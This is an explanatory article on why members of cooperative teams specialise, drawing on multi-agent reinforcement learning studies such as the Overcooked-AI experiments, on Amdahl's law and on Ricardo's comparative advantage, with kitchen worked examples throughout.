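# Unequal skills as a cause of specialisation in cooperative teams

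## What specialisation is and how it is measured

Specialisation, or division of labour, means that the members of a team spend their effort on different subtasks. It occurs in ant colonies, factories, robot fleets and groups of cooperating AI programs. In a simple case, two cooks share a kitchen and the goal of serving as many bowls of soup as possible before closing, and nobody keeps a separate tally for each cook. After a week, one cook does nearly all the chopping and the other does nearly all the plating.

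Several things could have produced that split. The kitchen may have a single chopping board, so only one cook can chop at a time. One cook may be faster with a knife. The owner may have written a rota. Or the cooks may be equally good at everything, and the split may have lasted simply because one of them happened to pick up the knife first. A visitor who watched for an hour would see the same split in all four cases, so anyone who attributes it to unequal skill has to rule out the other three explanations.

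### Skill, behaviour and assigned role

An agent is any person, animal, robot or program that chooses actions. Its capabilities, or skills, are what it can do and how fast or reliably it can do it, regardless of what it is doing at the moment. A cook who chops quickly still has that skill on a day spent washing up. Some skills are innate in the sense that they exist before the team starts work, such as those a robot has because of its legs or a language model has from its training. Specialisation is about what an agent does, so a cook who only plates food is specialised even if they could chop just as well. An assigned role is an instruction, which agents may not follow.

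A team is homogeneous if its members have the same capabilities, even if they behave differently, and heterogeneous if their capabilities differ. Two equally able cooks who do different subtasks are a homogeneous team that specialises. A fast cook and a slow cook who each make whole soups are a heterogeneous team of generalists, meaning agents that perform all the subtasks of a job.

*Beyond Division of Labor* (Yang, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that separated roles from skills. In each team, one language model played the Planner, the Executor and the Reviewer, so the members could not differ in skill. With role instructions, all three members gave their own final answer in at most 12% of first rounds. When the researchers replaced those instructions with one identical prompt, the figure rose to at least 85% for each of the three models they tested. Part of the rise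 occurred because the new prompt asked every agent for its current answer. Without roles, the first answers of two models were about as accurate as before, and those of the third were five percentage points more accurate.

The instructions also did not guarantee that the agents divided the work. In another version, the Planner had to reply in a format with no space for an answer, but it could still work the problem out. A model acting as judge found no real division of labour in 7% to 19% of the first rounds sampled.

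Conversely, people on Wikipedia often divide work without anyone assigning roles. Baillie-Dawe, Bothorel and Jullien (2026), in *Teams Without Teams*, studied 52,437 medical articles and more than ten million edits by people who had never formally joined a team. Their method uses the author, time and type of each recorded action, along with the earlier contribution it builds on, but not contributors' titles. It looks for role differentiation in how the types of action are distributed among contributors.

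Papers use "specialisation" in different senses. *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability* (Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams et al., 2025) defines it as the "differentiation of agents' policies, capabilities, or roles". *The Principle of Maximum Heterogeneity Optimises Productivity in Distributed Production Systems* (2026) treats it as a property of skill alone. In that paper, an agent's abilities form a curve over the space of possible skills, and an agent with a narrower curve is more specialised, even if it has not yet done any work. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (2025) uses "behavioral heterogeneity" as its term for agents that specialise. The claim that unequal skills cause specialisation can be tested only if specialisation refers to what the agents do. If it means having narrow skills, the claim is close to true by definition.

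### Teams that share one reward

Much of the evidence comes from multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), in which researchers train several agents at once by trial and error. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines cooperative MARL as the kind in which all agents receive a single joint reward. At each step, every agent sees part of the world and chooses an action, the combined actions change the world, and the team receives one reward. In a simulated kitchen, the team might receive a point for each soup delivered, regardless of which cook did the chopping.

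An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Agent $i$'s policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ gives the probability that it takes action $a_i$ after the history $h_i$ of what it has seen and done. In current work the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network towards choices that brought more reward. The best joint policy is the set of individual policies, one per agent, with the highest expected total reward for the team.

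Because the cooks share one reward, neither earns more by doing the more pleasant job, so wages and rivalry cannot explain why they specialise. The reward also includes no bonus for dividing the work. If they specialise anyway, the cause is their abilities, the kitchen, their instructions or chance events during learning.

### Two ways to classify differences

Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Reinforcement Learning*, sort teams by where the differences between members come from. A team is physically heterogeneous when at least one member differs in hardware or physical constraints. It is behaviourally heterogeneous when two members could respond differently to the same input. They further divide behaviourally heterogeneous teams by whether the members pursue the same objective. The combinations give five kinds of team.

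| Bodies | Behavioural model | Objective | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Same | Not a factor | Robots with different sensors whose scans go into one common map |
| Different | Different | Same | Robots with different top speeds that cover an area together |
| Different | Different | Different | A mixed group that maps a disaster site, with separate sub-tasks for each type of robot |
| Same | Different | Same | Two identical drones at one site, where one surveys from afar and directs the other to spots that need a closer look |
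| Same | Different | Different | Groups of identical robots, each with its own part of a larger job |

The drones are like the two equally able cooks. Unequal skill corresponds only loosely to the rows with different bodies. Bettini and colleagues say only that physical differences might lead to different capabilities, and two physically identical drones can differ in skill if engineers trained only one to land on a moving ship. The taxonomy also leaves out degrees of difference and changes over time, such as a battery running down.

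One example from Bettini and colleagues shows how a difference in bodies can settle who does what. Two robots, one heavier than the other, share a reward equal to the highest speed either reaches minus the energy both spend. The best plan is for the heavy robot to stay still while the light one goes as fast as it can. The two can manage this even when they run the same policy. Both push off from rest with the same force, but the light one gains more speed. The robots are then in different situations, so the shared policy makes them act differently. The researchers call this difference in behaviour "apparent" heterogeneity, and they go on to train teams whose policies can truly differ.

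A finer classification comes from Hu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, who go through the mathematical parts of a MARL problem and ask where two agents could differ. They arrive at five types:

- **Observation:** the agents receive different information about the same state of the world.
- **Response transition:** the same circumstances change the agents' own states differently. In the test scenario for this type, the agents have different maximum speeds.
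- **Effect transition:** the agents' actions change the rest of the world differently. In the test scenario, one group repels nearby objects and the other attracts them.
- **Objective:** the agents have different reward functions.
- **Policy:** the agents choose differently after the same observation.

Response and effect differences are clearly differences in skill, because they determine what happens when an agent tries to do something. Observation differences usually are too, as when one robot has a longer sensor range, but the formal definition also covers differences that don't affect skill. For example, Hu and colleagues test this type by giving two groups the same readings in a different order, which makes neither group less able. Objective differences are not differences in skill, and they don't arise in a team with one shared reward.

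Differences in policy are harder to classify because they can be either specialisation or unequal skill, depending on when they arose. Two agents that start out alike and learn different habits while working in the team have specialised. If one language model had more training in programming than another before the team began, their policies also differ, but the difference is one of skill.

Differences in skill and differences in behaviour did not always occur together in the battles that Hu and colleagues staged in the video game *StarCraft*. In one of the easier battles, a mixed force of three unit types drifted towards a single common policy, while roles still emerged in battles between units of one type. Hu and colleagues conclude that division of labour stems from heterogeneity, but their definition of heterogeneity includes differences that appear only once the agents interact with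 their surroundings. By that definition, two identical cooks become heterogeneous when they stand in different parts of the kitchen. This makes the conclusion hard to dispute, but of little help in deciding whether unequal skill caused the specialisation.

### Putting a number on behaviour

The commonest score for specialisation compares how two agents spread their actions. Mieczkowski and colleagues apply it to Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen in which two agents make soup. They count how often each trained agent does each of seven things, among them picking up onions, fetching bowls and serving, and divide by that agent's total. The result is one distribution per agent, $P_1$ and $P_2$. With $M$ as the average of the two, the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is

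$$\mathrm{JSD}(P_1,P_2)=\tfrac12\sum_a P_1(a)\log_2\frac{P_1(a)}{M(a)}+\tfrac12\sum_a P_2(a)\log_2\frac{P_2(a)}{M(a)}.$$

The JSD is the average amount of information, in bits, that knowing a single action gives about which cook did it, if each cook is equally likely to have done it. The score is 0 if both cooks do everything in the same proportions and 1 if their jobs never overlap, because the action then always identifies the cook.

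Now suppose one cook spends 90% of actions chopping and 10% plating, and the other does the reverse. The average $M$ is 50% chopping and 50% plating. The first cook's term is $0.9\log_2(0.9/0.5)+0.1\log_2(0.1/0.5)$, which is $0.763-0.232=0.531$. The second cook's term is the same by symmetry, so the JSD is about 0.53. This may look low for such an uneven split because the scale is far from linear. A 75/25 split against its reverse scores 0.19, and a 60/40 split scores 0.03.

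The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) ranges from 0 to 1 for two agents when logarithms are taken to base 2. With three cooks on three separate jobs, the same formula gives about 1.58. *MEAL* (2025), a benchmark in which agents learn a sequence of Overcooked-style tasks, keeps the score between 0 and 1 by averaging the JSD over pairs of agents. Its results also show why the score is useful alongside a count of soups delivered, because agents kept delivering soup while the way they divided the work changed.

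The JSD depends only on the proportion of actions each cook spends on each task, so the same score can have different causes. Two cooks who split their actions 90/10 and 10/90 score 0.53 whether the reason is a single chopping board, one cook's faster chopping, a rota or an old habit. Cooks with unequal skills can also score 0, for example if one works twice as fast as the other but both spend half their actions chopping and half plating. Finding the cause requires changing the skills or the kitchen and seeing whether the score changes, as Mieczkowski and colleagues do with the number of pots and the width of the passages.

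The score also depends on the time period and the list of tasks the observer chooses. Two cooks who swap jobs at noon are fully specialised in the morning and in the afternoon, but they score 0 over the whole day. If one cook handles only onions and the other only tomatoes, they count as specialists only if the list treats the two vegetables as separate tasks.

A different approach compares the policies themselves. Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *System Neural Diversity*, take situations that the team meets in practice, measure how far apart two agents' choices would be in each one, and average over situations and then over pairs of agents. Their measure compares what agents would do in each other's place, whereas the JSD compares what they did. The heavy and light robots with a common policy score exactly zero, although one moves off quickly and the other stays where it is. The method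 also requires all agents to have the same observations and actions available, so it cannot be applied to many of the teams whose skills differ most, such as a drone paired with a wheeled robot.

### Differences that help the team

Agents can also drift apart for no good reason, through noise in training for instance. Li, Martinoli and Abu-Mostafa (2004), in *Learning and Measuring Specialization in Collaborative Swarm Systems*, call any difference among members diversity and reserve "specialisation" for the part of diversity that improves the team's performance. They measure it as

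$$S=\mathrm{corr}(D,R)\times D,$$

where $D$ is the team's diversity, $R$ is its performance, and the correlation runs over the course of learning. If the team does worse as its members diverge, $S$ is negative.

Their test was a simulation of robots that pull sticks out of the ground. Each stick needs two robots, and the robots can differ only in how long they hold a stick while waiting for help. All of them started with the same waiting time and adjusted it by trial and error. With four sticks and only a few robots, every robot may end up holding a different stick, leaving none free to help. In these small swarms, robots that could learn different waiting times pulled more sticks than robots that shared one setting. With six robots, at least one is always free to help, and the advantage disappeared. As the swarms grew, diversity stayed roughly level but specialisation in Li and colleagues'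 sense fell, and at six robots further diversity went with slightly worse results.

The robots have identical bodies, so these are homogeneous teams whose members come to behave differently, and the gain does not come from unequal skill. The distinction is still useful, because a high JSD does not prove that a team benefits from its split. The formula for $S$ is weaker than the idea behind it, because performance and the differences between members both tend to increase during learning, so the two can correlate even if neither affects the other. Li and colleagues also noticed that some of their values changed with the length of the measuring window and the total learning time. Their comparison with swarms that had to keep one common setting is better evidence, because both kinds of swarm kept learning but members could differ in only one of them.

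## How equally able agents come to specialise

Two cooks who are equally good at everything can still specialise, with one chopping and the other plating. One reason is that they share equipment. If only one person can use the chopping board at a time, a second cook who wants to chop has to wait. Another reason is how the team earns its reward, since some jobs need one person's full attention and gain nothing from two people's half attention. Researchers have modelled both explanations mathematically and tested them on simulated agents of equal ability. They also found that learning by trial and error can lead equally able agents to specialise even when this slows the team down.

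### Amdahl's law

The argument from waiting comes from computing, where engineers have long known that doubling the number of processors rarely halves the time. The computer architect Gene Amdahl gave the reason in 1967. Suppose one worker needs an hour for a job. A team of $s$ workers can share a fraction $p$ of it, and the rest has to happen in sequence. The shared part then takes $p/s$ of an hour and the rest still takes $1-p$, so the team beats the single worker by a factor of

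$$S=\frac{1}{(1-p)+\dfrac{p}{s}}.$$

If the workers can share 95% of the job, the speedup over one worker approaches 20 times as the team grows. If they can share only half, a team of five works 1.67 times as fast as one worker, and no team can more than double the speed.

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested whether the law also holds for teams of language models. They gave one to five copies of the same model twenty programming subtasks, assigned to the copies in advance. In the most parallel version, eighteen of the subtasks were independent of one another. In a mixed version ten formed a chain, and in the most serial version sixteen depended on each other. For five agents the law allows speed-ups of at most 3.57, 1.67 and 1.19 respectively. The measured speed-ups followed the same order, and the serial jobs gained almost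 nothing from extra agents. On the parallel jobs the typical speed-up was 2.19, significantly below the limit. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash accounted for most of the shortfall, while teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not fall significantly below the limit. The law therefore gives an upper limit on speed-up, because it does not account for the time a team loses to coordination.

Copies of one model have the same skills, so the differences between the three versions came from the structure of the jobs. Because the researchers assigned the subtasks themselves, the experiment measures speed but does not show how the agents would have divided the work on their own.

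### From processors to cooks

Amdahl's law divides work into a part that any number of workers can share and a part that cannot be shared. Some kitchen work falls between the two, since two pots are enough for two cooks but too few for three. Mieczkowski and colleagues, who measured specialisation in Overcooked-AI, therefore divide a job into $m$ subtasks and give each one its own limit on the number of workers. Their model uses three quantities.

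- **The time share** $f(i)$ is the fraction of the whole job that subtask $i$ takes. The shares add up to 1. In a simulated kitchen the researchers estimate them mostly from walking distances.
- **The bottleneck capacity** $B_i$ is the number of agents who can do subtask $i$ at once. Equipment and floor space each set a limit, and the tighter one counts.
- **The subtask speed-up** is the factor by which subtask $i$ gets faster when an $N$th agent joins $N-1$ others:

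$$s(N,B_i)=\frac{\min(N,B_i)}{\min(N-1,B_i)}.$$

With one pot, a second cook changes nothing, because $\min(2,1)/\min(1,1)=1$. With two pots the second cook doubles the speed, and a third adds nothing, because $\min(3,2)/\min(2,2)=1$. The speed-up for the whole job, which Mieczkowski and colleagues call task parallelizability, combines the subtasks in the same way as Amdahl's law:

$$S(N,B)=\frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} f(i)/s(N,B_i)}.$$

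Suppose half the work of making a soup happens at a chopping board that only one cook can use, and the other half can happen anywhere. For two cooks the subtask speed-ups are 1 and 2, so

$$S=\frac{1}{0.5/1+0.5/2}=\frac{1}{0.75}\approx 1.33.$$

If the kitchen had a second board, $S$ would be 2. The researchers hypothesise that agents specialise when $S$ is low, because a second generalist then adds little and would do better to take over a complementary subtask. When $S$ is high, two generalists can each make whole soups without getting in each other's way, and neither has to wait for a handover, as specialists sometimes do.

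The figure of 1.33 assumes that one cook stands idle whenever the other is chopping. Suppose a soup takes one cook ten minutes, five of them at the chopping board, so that a lone cook makes six an hour. The formula then allows two generalists to make eight. Two specialists, one chopping and the other finishing the soups, can make eleven in the first hour, because the first soup takes ten minutes and another follows every five. But two generalists can also make eleven if they start five minutes apart, so that one chops while the other finishes a soup, and then swap.

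Mieczkowski and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Their model does not cover agents who switch roles, because it keeps Amdahl's assumption that subtasks do not overlap. It also assumes that agents can switch without penalty. In a real kitchen, cooks who swap roles have to walk, may collide in the passage, and are both delayed whenever one runs late. Specialists have an advantage over well-timed generalists because they avoid these problems. The formula includes none of them, and it does not calculate how fast specialists would be. A low $S$ is therefore a reason to expect specialisation, but it does not prove that specialisation is faster.

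The formula has a smaller problem with teams of more than two. In the example, it gives $S=1/(0.5/1+0.5/1.5)=1.2$ for a third cook, while Amdahl's law, applied first to two cooks and then to three, gives an improvement by a factor of only 1.125. The formula uses the time shares of a cook working alone, but with two cooks the board already takes up two thirds of the team's time. This does not affect the experiments, which all used pairs.

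### Tests in simulated kitchens

The kitchens in Overcooked-AI are grids of squares, and the simplest recipe has four subtasks: carry an onion to the pot, cook it, bring a bowl to the pot and carry the soup to the serving counter. Each extra ingredient adds a subtask. Mieczkowski and colleagues vary the equipment limit by adding or removing pots, bowls and other stations. They measure the limit set by space with edge betweenness centrality, a measure from network theory that reflects how many of the shortest routes between pairs of places use a given step between squares. A doorway that everyone must use to reach the stove scores high.

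For the first experiment, the researchers built 3,200 kitchens from 14 floor plans, 16 sets of stations and five recipes. In each kitchen they trained two agents together for ten million steps. The agents had separate neural networks of the same size and learned by the same method, so neither started with an advantage in skill. The agents also earned small rewards for useful actions, such as adding an onion the recipe still needed, but these rewards shrank to zero over the first 2.5 million steps. The researchers ran the training five times in each kitchen from different random starting points, kept the run with the most deliveries, and used the JSD to score how differently its two agents behaved.

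Most pairs specialised. Of all pairs, 74.9% had a JSD of at least 0.5, which indicates a strong split, and almost half scored above 0.9. The 22.3% that scored below 0.1 were effectively generalists.

As expected, agents specialised more in kitchens that limited parallel work. Specialisation scores averaged 0.77 in kitchens with one pot and 0.57 in those with two. They averaged 0.61 in kitchens with few spatial bottlenecks and 0.86 in those with the worst bottlenecks. Extra bowls or serving counters made no significant difference, presumably because the agents queued for the pot. Recipes had a less consistent effect. Specialisation rose from 0.54 with one ingredient to 0.73 with two, then fell to 0.67 with three. Soups that included a tomato scored highest, at 0.77 and 0.82, compared with 0.56 to 0.65 for soups made only of onions. Part of that difference may come from how the score is calculated,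 because tomatoes add two more kinds of action on which the agents can differ.

Across the 14 floor plans, the correlation between $S$ and the JSD averaged −0.486, so kitchens where generalists could work side by side produced fewer specialists. The correlation ranged from −0.70 in an L-shaped kitchen to −0.24 in one with two islands, and in three floor plans it was not statistically significant. The researchers also fitted a rule that used $S$ alone to sort kitchens into high and low specialisation. It was right 74.2% of the time, about as often as a rule that always guessed "specialised" would have been. Its predictions of high specialisation were correct in 93% of cases, but its predictions of low specialisation were correct in fewer than half.

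Agents specialised more in larger kitchens, even after the researchers allowed for pots and passages, so the second experiment used only five-by-five grids. Six arrangements of counters, one or two pots, four placements of the stations and three onion recipes gave 144 cases, four of which were dropped. In this experiment 58% of the pairs specialised, down from 75% in the first. The correlation between $S$ and the JSD strengthened to −0.667, and the sorting rule reached 90.9% accuracy.

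That last figure rests on very few cases. The researchers averaged over station placements, which left 36 combinations, and tested the rule only on a held-out subset of these. The published scores are exactly what ten correct answers out of eleven would give. The averages for particular kitchens are easier to trust. The mean JSD was 0.68 with one pot and 0.28 with two, and deliveries were about a quarter higher with two. Among the six counter layouts, one with a long divider had a mean JSD of 0.75, and the other five had means between 0.30 and 0.40.

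The agents had the same body, and neither had a head start or an assigned role, yet adding or removing a pot changed how they divided the work. This is good evidence that bottlenecks alone can cause specialisation. Mieczkowski and colleagues conclude that a designer who wants agents to take on different roles can rearrange the room without changing the training method. A revised version of the paper adds a closed-form bound and tests on two other standard benchmarks, the battles of the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge and the simple movement tasks of the Multi-Particle Environment.

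### Why larger kitchens produce more specialists

The effect of size needed a separate experiment because $S$ does not explain it. A big kitchen with plenty of pots should suit generalists well.

Equally able agents probably specialise because of how they learn. They discover by trial and error what to do in each situation, and the number of possible situations, the state space, grows quickly with floor area. Two cooks can stand in 90 different arrangements on ten free squares and in 1,560 on forty. A generalist needs to learn the whole sequence from onion to serving counter, and all the routes involved, while another cook moves across them. A specialist who only carries onions can ignore most of the kitchen. Once one agent has settled on the onions, the other helps the team more by fetching bowls, and then neither gains by changing its behaviour alone. Learning can stop there even if both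 would do better by changing together, which is why Mieczkowski and colleagues describe specialisation as locally optimal.

Their third experiment enlarged the kitchen in seven steps without changing the best strategy. The agents could explore the extra squares in one version but could not reach them in the other. Unreachable squares still make learning harder, because each agent receives 27 numbers for every square of the grid, reachable or not. The researchers ran each setting with two recipes and ten random starting points, for 280 runs in all.

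For the three-onion soup, the best strategy was for both agents to make whole soups. In the smallest kitchen, the mean JSD was 0.31 and the agents delivered 13.7 soups on average. In the largest, where they had more ground to explore, they took on separate jobs, with a mean JSD of 0.75, and delivered only 6.7 soups. For the one-onion soup, the JSD also rose with more ground to explore, from 0.75 to 1.00, but deliveries hardly changed.

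Adding unreachable squares had a less clear effect. With the three-onion soup, every larger kitchen scored above the smallest one, but the scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.99 with no trend by size. In two of the sizes, only five of the ten runs produced agents that did anything meaningful. It seems that harder learning hurts performance and that having space to explore pushes agents into separate jobs. The evidence that irrelevant information alone pushes them into separate jobs is weak.

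*A Normative Account of Specialization* (Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes the same finding more favourably, suggesting that specialising may reduce the burden of learning. Both descriptions can be true, because an agent with limited practice may be wise to learn only half a job well, even though it should learn the rest if practice is unlimited. A split between two equally able agents therefore does not prove that the split was worth making, or even that there was a bottleneck.

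### Pairs of people

*Resource bottlenecks determine when human and machine teams decide to specialise* (2026) covers seven large experiments with pairs of people and pairs of AI agents, all based on one principle from distributed computing. The human pairs closely followed the predicted effect of bottlenecks, although the tasks were new to them. Agents trained by multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) arrived at similar solutions after millions of steps of practice, so it is unlikely that people specialise at bottlenecks only because they lack practice.

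The two kinds of pair also behaved differently in places, and the researchers traced some of the differences to biases in the training algorithms. Others arose because the AI agents occasionally got round a bottleneck by coordinating their movements more precisely than people could, like the two generalists who start five minutes apart at the chopping board. That works if neither arrives late. People sometimes do, so for them a fixed division of labour is a safer way to keep the board in use.

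### When the reward favours splitting up

Agents can also have reason to specialise when a room has no bottlenecks. In *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, Amir, Bettini and Prorok leave out floor plans and queues and study only how a team's reward depends on which agents put effort into which tasks.

In their model, each of $N$ agents has one unit of effort to spread over $M$ tasks, and $r_{ij}$ is the amount that agent $i$ puts into task $j$. An inner rule $T$ turns the efforts on a task into a score for that task. An outer rule $U$ then turns the task scores into a single reward for the team. Either rule might be a sum, an average, the highest value or the lowest. Let $R_{\text{hom}}$ be the best reward the team can get if every agent has to divide its effort in the same way, and $R_{\text{het}}$ the best it can get if each agent is free to choose. The researchers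 call the difference the heterogeneity gain:

$$\Delta R=R_{\text{het}}-R_{\text{hom}}.$$

Despite the name, all the agents have the same budget and the same abilities.

Two equally able cooks have two tasks, watching the soup and watching the door. Each task's score is the largest share of attention any one cook gives it, because a second person watching the same pot adds nothing. The team's reward is the lower of the two scores, because a burnt soup or a missed customer would spoil the evening. If both cooks must behave alike, the best they can do is give each task half their attention, so both scores and the reward are ½. If one watches the soup and the other the door, both scores and the reward are 1, a gain of ½. With $M$ tasks and at least $M$ cooks, cooks who behave alike get $1/M$ and specialised cooks get 1, so the gain is $(M-1)/M$.

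The result depends on the choice of rules. The gains below are for the same two cooks and two tasks, with effort that they can divide as finely as they like.

| A task's score is | Reward is the lowest score | Reward is the average score | Reward is the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| the lowest effort | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the average effort | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the best single effort | ½ | ½ | 0 |

When the team's efforts on a task are averaged, two half-efforts are worth as much as one whole effort, so it makes no difference who does what. When the lowest effort on a task counts, everyone has to take part in every task, so specialising hurts the team. When only the best task matters, the whole team can work on that task, so identical behaviour is good enough. If agents must each pick one task instead of dividing their effort, two cooks who behave identically always leave a task undone. Splitting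 up then helps even when efforts are averaged, provided the lowest task score sets the reward.

The theorems extend this from a few rules to whole families of them. A rule is Schur-convex if, for a fixed total, its value never falls as the efforts become more unequal. The sum of the squared efforts is one example, since it is ½ for two half-efforts and 1 for one whole effort. The value of a Schur-concave rule never rises as the efforts become more unequal. An example is the sum of the square roots, which is about 1.41 for the two halves and 1 for the whole.

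If every task's score strictly rises when the same total effort is divided less equally among the agents, and the team's reward rises with each score, then letting agents specialise always beats making them behave alike, unless the best identical plan already has everyone working full time on a single task. The proof constructs a better plan from the best identical one. For example, if that plan has four cooks each spend three quarters of their effort on chopping and a quarter on plating, chopping gets three cooks' worth of effort and plating gets one. If three cooks instead chop full time and the fourth plates full time, the total effort on each task is unchanged but more concentrated, so both scores go up.

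If the task scores favour even effort, the same argument in reverse shows that any specialised plan can be evened out without loss, so the gain is zero. A third theorem, on the outer rule, covers the case where the task scores always add up to the same total and the team's reward favours unequal scores. The best plan is then to put everyone on one task, and the gain is again zero.

If a task's score is a sum of separate contributions, equally able agents gain by specialising when half the effort gives less than half the result. This is often true in ordinary work, for instance when an oven has to heat up before anyone can bake. The softmax rule lies between averaging the efforts and counting only the best one. It is a weighted average that gives more weight to larger efforts as its temperature $t$ rises. With two agents, two tasks and an outer rule that averages the scores, the gain from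 specialising is at least $e^t/(e^t+1)-\tfrac12$. This bound is 0 at $t=0$, about 0.23 at $t=1$ and 0.38 at $t=2$, and it approaches the ½ in the table as $t$ grows.

Amir, Bettini and Prorok apply the theory to two well-known games. In a team version of Colonel Blotto, commanders distribute troops over battlefields against a fixed opponent, and only the total force on each field matters. Two half-contingents count as much as a whole one, so commanders gain nothing by specialising. They would gain if troops under different commanders fought less well together. In level-based foraging, agents gather items of food, some of which may take several agents to lift. Agents that behave identically all walk to the same item. If each item needs only one agent, a team that spreads out can collect as many items at a time as it has members, provided there are enough items. The game allows agents to have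 different skill levels, but the researchers set every level to 1 for this analysis.

They then checked whether learning agents find these gains. In a one-step game with four agents and four tasks, the learned gains matched the predicted ones for all nine combinations of lowest, average and highest. In a second game, agents move towards goals, and their effort depends on how close they get. Again, only the two combinations with a gain in the table rewarded agents for behaving differently. The predictions also held in a game of tag with two chasers and two runners, where an agent either catches a runner or doesn't, and in a football drill where one player must score while the other blocks an opponent.

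The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, using a program that adjusts the reward rules to widen the gap between a team with separate networks and a team that shares one. Starting from plain averages or sums, the program moved towards task scores that favour concentrated effort and a team reward that favours balance between tasks, the combination identified in the theorems.

"Identical" has slightly different meanings in the theorems and in these experiments. In the theorems, identical agents behave the same way. In the experiments, they run the same neural network but can still act differently, as the heavy and light robots with a shared policy did. When the researchers let the agents sense one another better, the gap between teams with a shared network and teams with separate networks disappeared. The agents still had to split up to earn the full reward, but they no longer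 needed different policies to do it, because a shared rule such as "take the goal that your teammate is further from" sends two identical agents to different places. A gain measured in this way shows that separate networks help when information is limited, and it can vanish while specialisation remains just as useful.

The paper leaves open how an environment's physical workings interact with the shape of the reward. In a kitchen, the pots and passages determine how much work can happen at once, and the reward determines whether half-finished soups are worth anything. Either could lead equally able cooks to divide the work.

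### Equal ability as an assumption

Mieczkowski and colleagues list as a limitation that their model assumes all agents are equally capable, when agents can also specialise because different skills make them more efficient at certain tasks. The formula for $S$ has no term for which agent does the work. For two cooks in a kitchen with two chopping boards and room for everyone, $S=2$ and the model predicts that both will make whole soups, even if one chops four times as fast as the other.

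## How unequal skills produce specialisation

If one cook chops four times as fast as a teammate, whether the team gains from having that cook do the chopping depends on how fast the two are at everything else. If the faster chopper also plates four times as fast, the team makes the same number of dishes however they divide the work. If the two plate at the same speed, the team does better when they take different jobs, even if the kitchen has enough boards and room for everyone.

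The best division of work assigns each subtask to the member who gives up less of the other subtask by doing it. How much each member gives up depends on how fast they do each subtask.

### Two cooks and one dish

Suppose a dish needs one round of chopping and one plating. In an hour, cook A can do 6 rounds of chopping or 4 platings, and cook B can do 3 rounds of chopping or 1 plating. Each cook can divide the hour between the two tasks as they like, and passing chopped food between them takes no time.

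If the cooks work separately, A spends 10 minutes chopping and 15 plating for each dish, so A makes 2.4 dishes an hour. B spends 20 minutes chopping and an hour plating, so B makes 0.75. Together they make 3.15 dishes an hour.

Plating a dish takes A 15 minutes, in which A could do 1.5 chops, and takes B an hour, in which B could do 3. Economists call the chops given up the opportunity cost of the plating. When a plating moves from B to A, B does 3 more chops and A does 1.5 fewer, so the team gains 1.5 chops with the same number of platings.

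The team can repeat this swap until B only chops. B then does 3 chops an hour. A spends 10% of the time chopping, which adds 0.6 chops an hour, and the rest plating, at 3.6 platings an hour. The team makes 3.6 dishes an hour, 14% more than before, although neither cook has become faster.

With the roles reversed, B only plates and manages one plating an hour. A does best by spending half the hour on each job, which adds 3 chops and 2 platings, so the team makes 3.0 dishes. Two cooks working separately would make more. The JSD score is 0 for the separate cooks, 0.69 for the best arrangement and 0.40 for the reversed one. The reversed team therefore counts as fairly specialised, although the wrong cook has each job.

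The table gives dishes per hour for different versions of B, while A's speeds stay the same. "Chopping first" means B plates only when the team has enough chops, and "plating first" means the opposite.

| B's hourly speed | Cooks work separately | B puts chopping first | B puts plating first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 chops or 1 plating | 3.15 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| 3 chops or 2 platings | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
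| 6 chops or 4 platings | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 3 chops or no platings | 2.4 | 3.6 | 2.4 |

In the second row, B works at half A's speed in both jobs. Either cook could now do 1.5 chops in the time a plating takes, so the team gains nothing by moving platings from one to the other. The difference in skill therefore gives the cooks no reason to specialise. In the third row, both cooks work at A's speeds, and again the division of work makes no difference.

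### Absolute and comparative advantage

Cook A has an absolute advantage in both jobs, meaning A is faster at each. B still has a comparative advantage in chopping, because B gives up a third of a plating for each chop, while A gives up two thirds.

The classic account of this idea comes from the economist David Ricardo's *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817). Ricardo supposed that England needed 100 men for a year to make a certain quantity of cloth and 120 to make a certain quantity of wine. Portugal needed 90 for the cloth and 80 for the wine, so it was better at both. If each country makes one lot of each, they need 390 men in total. If England makes both lots of cloth and Portugal both lots of wine, they need only 360 for the same output.

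In a footnote, Ricardo applied the same reasoning to two men who can both make shoes and hats. One is 20% better at making hats and a third better at making shoes. Ricardo concluded that the better man should make only shoes and the other only hats. Suppose the weaker man can make 15 hats or 15 pairs of shoes a week, and the better man 18 hats or 20 pairs. If the better man makes only hats and the weaker only shoes, they produce 18 hats and 15 pairs. If the weaker man switches to hats, the better man can make the 15 pairs in three quarters of a week and spend the rest of it making hats. They then produce 19.5 hats and the same 15 pairs. The gain is small because the better man's lead is nearly the same in both trades.

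Ricardo noted that if capital and labour could move freely between the countries, it would be better to make both the wine and the cloth in Portugal. Comparative advantage matters when the weaker producer's time cannot be exchanged for the stronger producer's, as when a team has to work with B but can choose which tasks B does. A head chef who could replace B with a second A would do so, and the team would make 4.8 dishes an hour.

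### When skills give a reason to specialise

Let $c_A$ and $p_A$ be the number of chops and platings that A can do in an hour, and $c_B$ and $p_B$ the same for B. When B gives up one plating, B gains time for $c_B/p_B$ chops. When A takes it on, A loses $c_A/p_A$ chops. The team's gain in chops is therefore

$$\frac{c_B}{p_B}-\frac{c_A}{p_A}.$$

Platings should move from B to A if the ratio of plating speed to speed at the other task is higher for A than for B, and from A to B if it is lower. Unequal skills therefore make specialisation worthwhile only if this ratio differs between members. A cook who is twice as fast as another at both tasks has the same ratio, so that difference in skill gives no reason to specialise.

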